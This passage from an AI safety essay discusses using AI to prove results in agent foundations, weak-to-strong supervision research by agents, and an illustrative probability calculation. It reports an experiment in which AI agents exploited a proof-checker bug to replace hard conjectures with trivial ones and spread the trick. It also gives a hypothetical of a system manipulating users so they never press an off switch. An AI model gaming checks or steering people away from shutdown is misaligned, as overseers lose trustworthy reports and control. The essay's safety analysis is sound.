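AI systems might also bring the theory date forward. They have become very good at mathematics, and Genewein and colleagues mention that OpenAI's systems have produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with computer-checkable proofs. In agent foundations, Duclaux and colleagues built an automated process for proving that pairs of programs like FairBot cooperate. Levine used AI to help write his invitation to mathematicians.

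Unlike most other work people might want from an AI system they don't trust, a proof can be trusted no matter who or what wrote it, once a reliable program has checked it. People could therefore use a potentially dangerous system to find proofs about how to make its successors safe, provided they could contain it while it worked.

The checking program does have to be reliable. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic checker that let agents replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents soon copied the trick and used it on unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating.

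A correct proof can also prove the wrong statement. Levine gives the example of an AI tool that proves a weaker statement than the mathematician intended, because somebody defined the task badly. This is a particular problem for agent foundations, where much of the difficulty is finding the right definitions. Somebody might ask for a proof that a system will never "take control" from its users. If the definition of "take control" covers only attempts to disable an off switch, the proof could be correct even if the system manipulates its users into never pressing the switch.

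AI systems should therefore speed up work on some parts of the theory more than others. Levine's question about how long a search two FairBots need before they cooperate is already precise, so it seems a good problem for a theorem-proving system. Nobody has yet put the questions of what a goal is, and how to recognise one inside a neural network, in a form that a computer could check.

Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that would make this difference permanent for systems like today's. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, argues that a system trained on human concepts may be able to recombine them but not discover fundamentally new ones. They think it highly improbable that a language model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. If the hypothesis is right, people would have to do most of the deconfusion themselves. But the example is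 a thought experiment, and few people could have reasoned their way from that science to general relativity either.

Anthropic's agents have already done some safety research. The company had them study how well a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one, with performance measured between a floor and a ceiling. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, though, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The result is encouraging for problems that can be scored, but agent foundations has few of them.

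### An illustrative calculation

Multiplying some invented probabilities shows how the three dates interact. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that AI systems come close enough to the ideal for prediction before they become dangerous. If they do, suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the theory is ready before the danger date, and if it is ready, a 0.5 chance that the people building the most dangerous systems use it. The chance that the theory helps in this way is

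$$0.3\times0.3\times0.5=0.045$$

or less than one in twenty. These numbers aren't estimates, and somebody else could reasonably choose very different ones.

Some uses of the theory don't need real systems to be close to the ideal. Someone who only wants to understand a particular failure can leave out the first factor, which raises the probability to $0.3\times0.5=0.15$, more than three times the earlier figure. They may not need a finished theory either. If the chance that the relevant part is ready is 0.8, the probability becomes $0.8\times0.5=0.4$. However, understanding one failure will usually do less to prevent a catastrophe than a theory that predicts what an AI system will do, so a higher chance of being useful isn't enough to make it the better use of a researcher's time.

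The calculation also leaves out the chance that danger comes first and people get through it. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that near-ideal agents arrive only after the danger date. Give people a 0.5 chance of still being in control by then, a 0.6 chance of having the theory, since they have had longer to work on it, and the same 0.5 chance of using it. This adds

$$0.4\times0.5\times0.6\times0.5=0.06$$

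and brings the total for prediction to 0.105. With these numbers, most of the theory's value for prediction comes from the order in which it arrives too late for the first dangerous systems.

The factors also affect each other. If near-ideal agents come early because AI research has sped up enormously, people will have less time to develop the theory. If that lowers the theory's chance of being ready from 0.3 to 0.1, the result falls from 0.045 to 0.015. But if the same AI systems are good at developing the theory, its chance of being ready might rise to 0.6, and the result would be 0.09.
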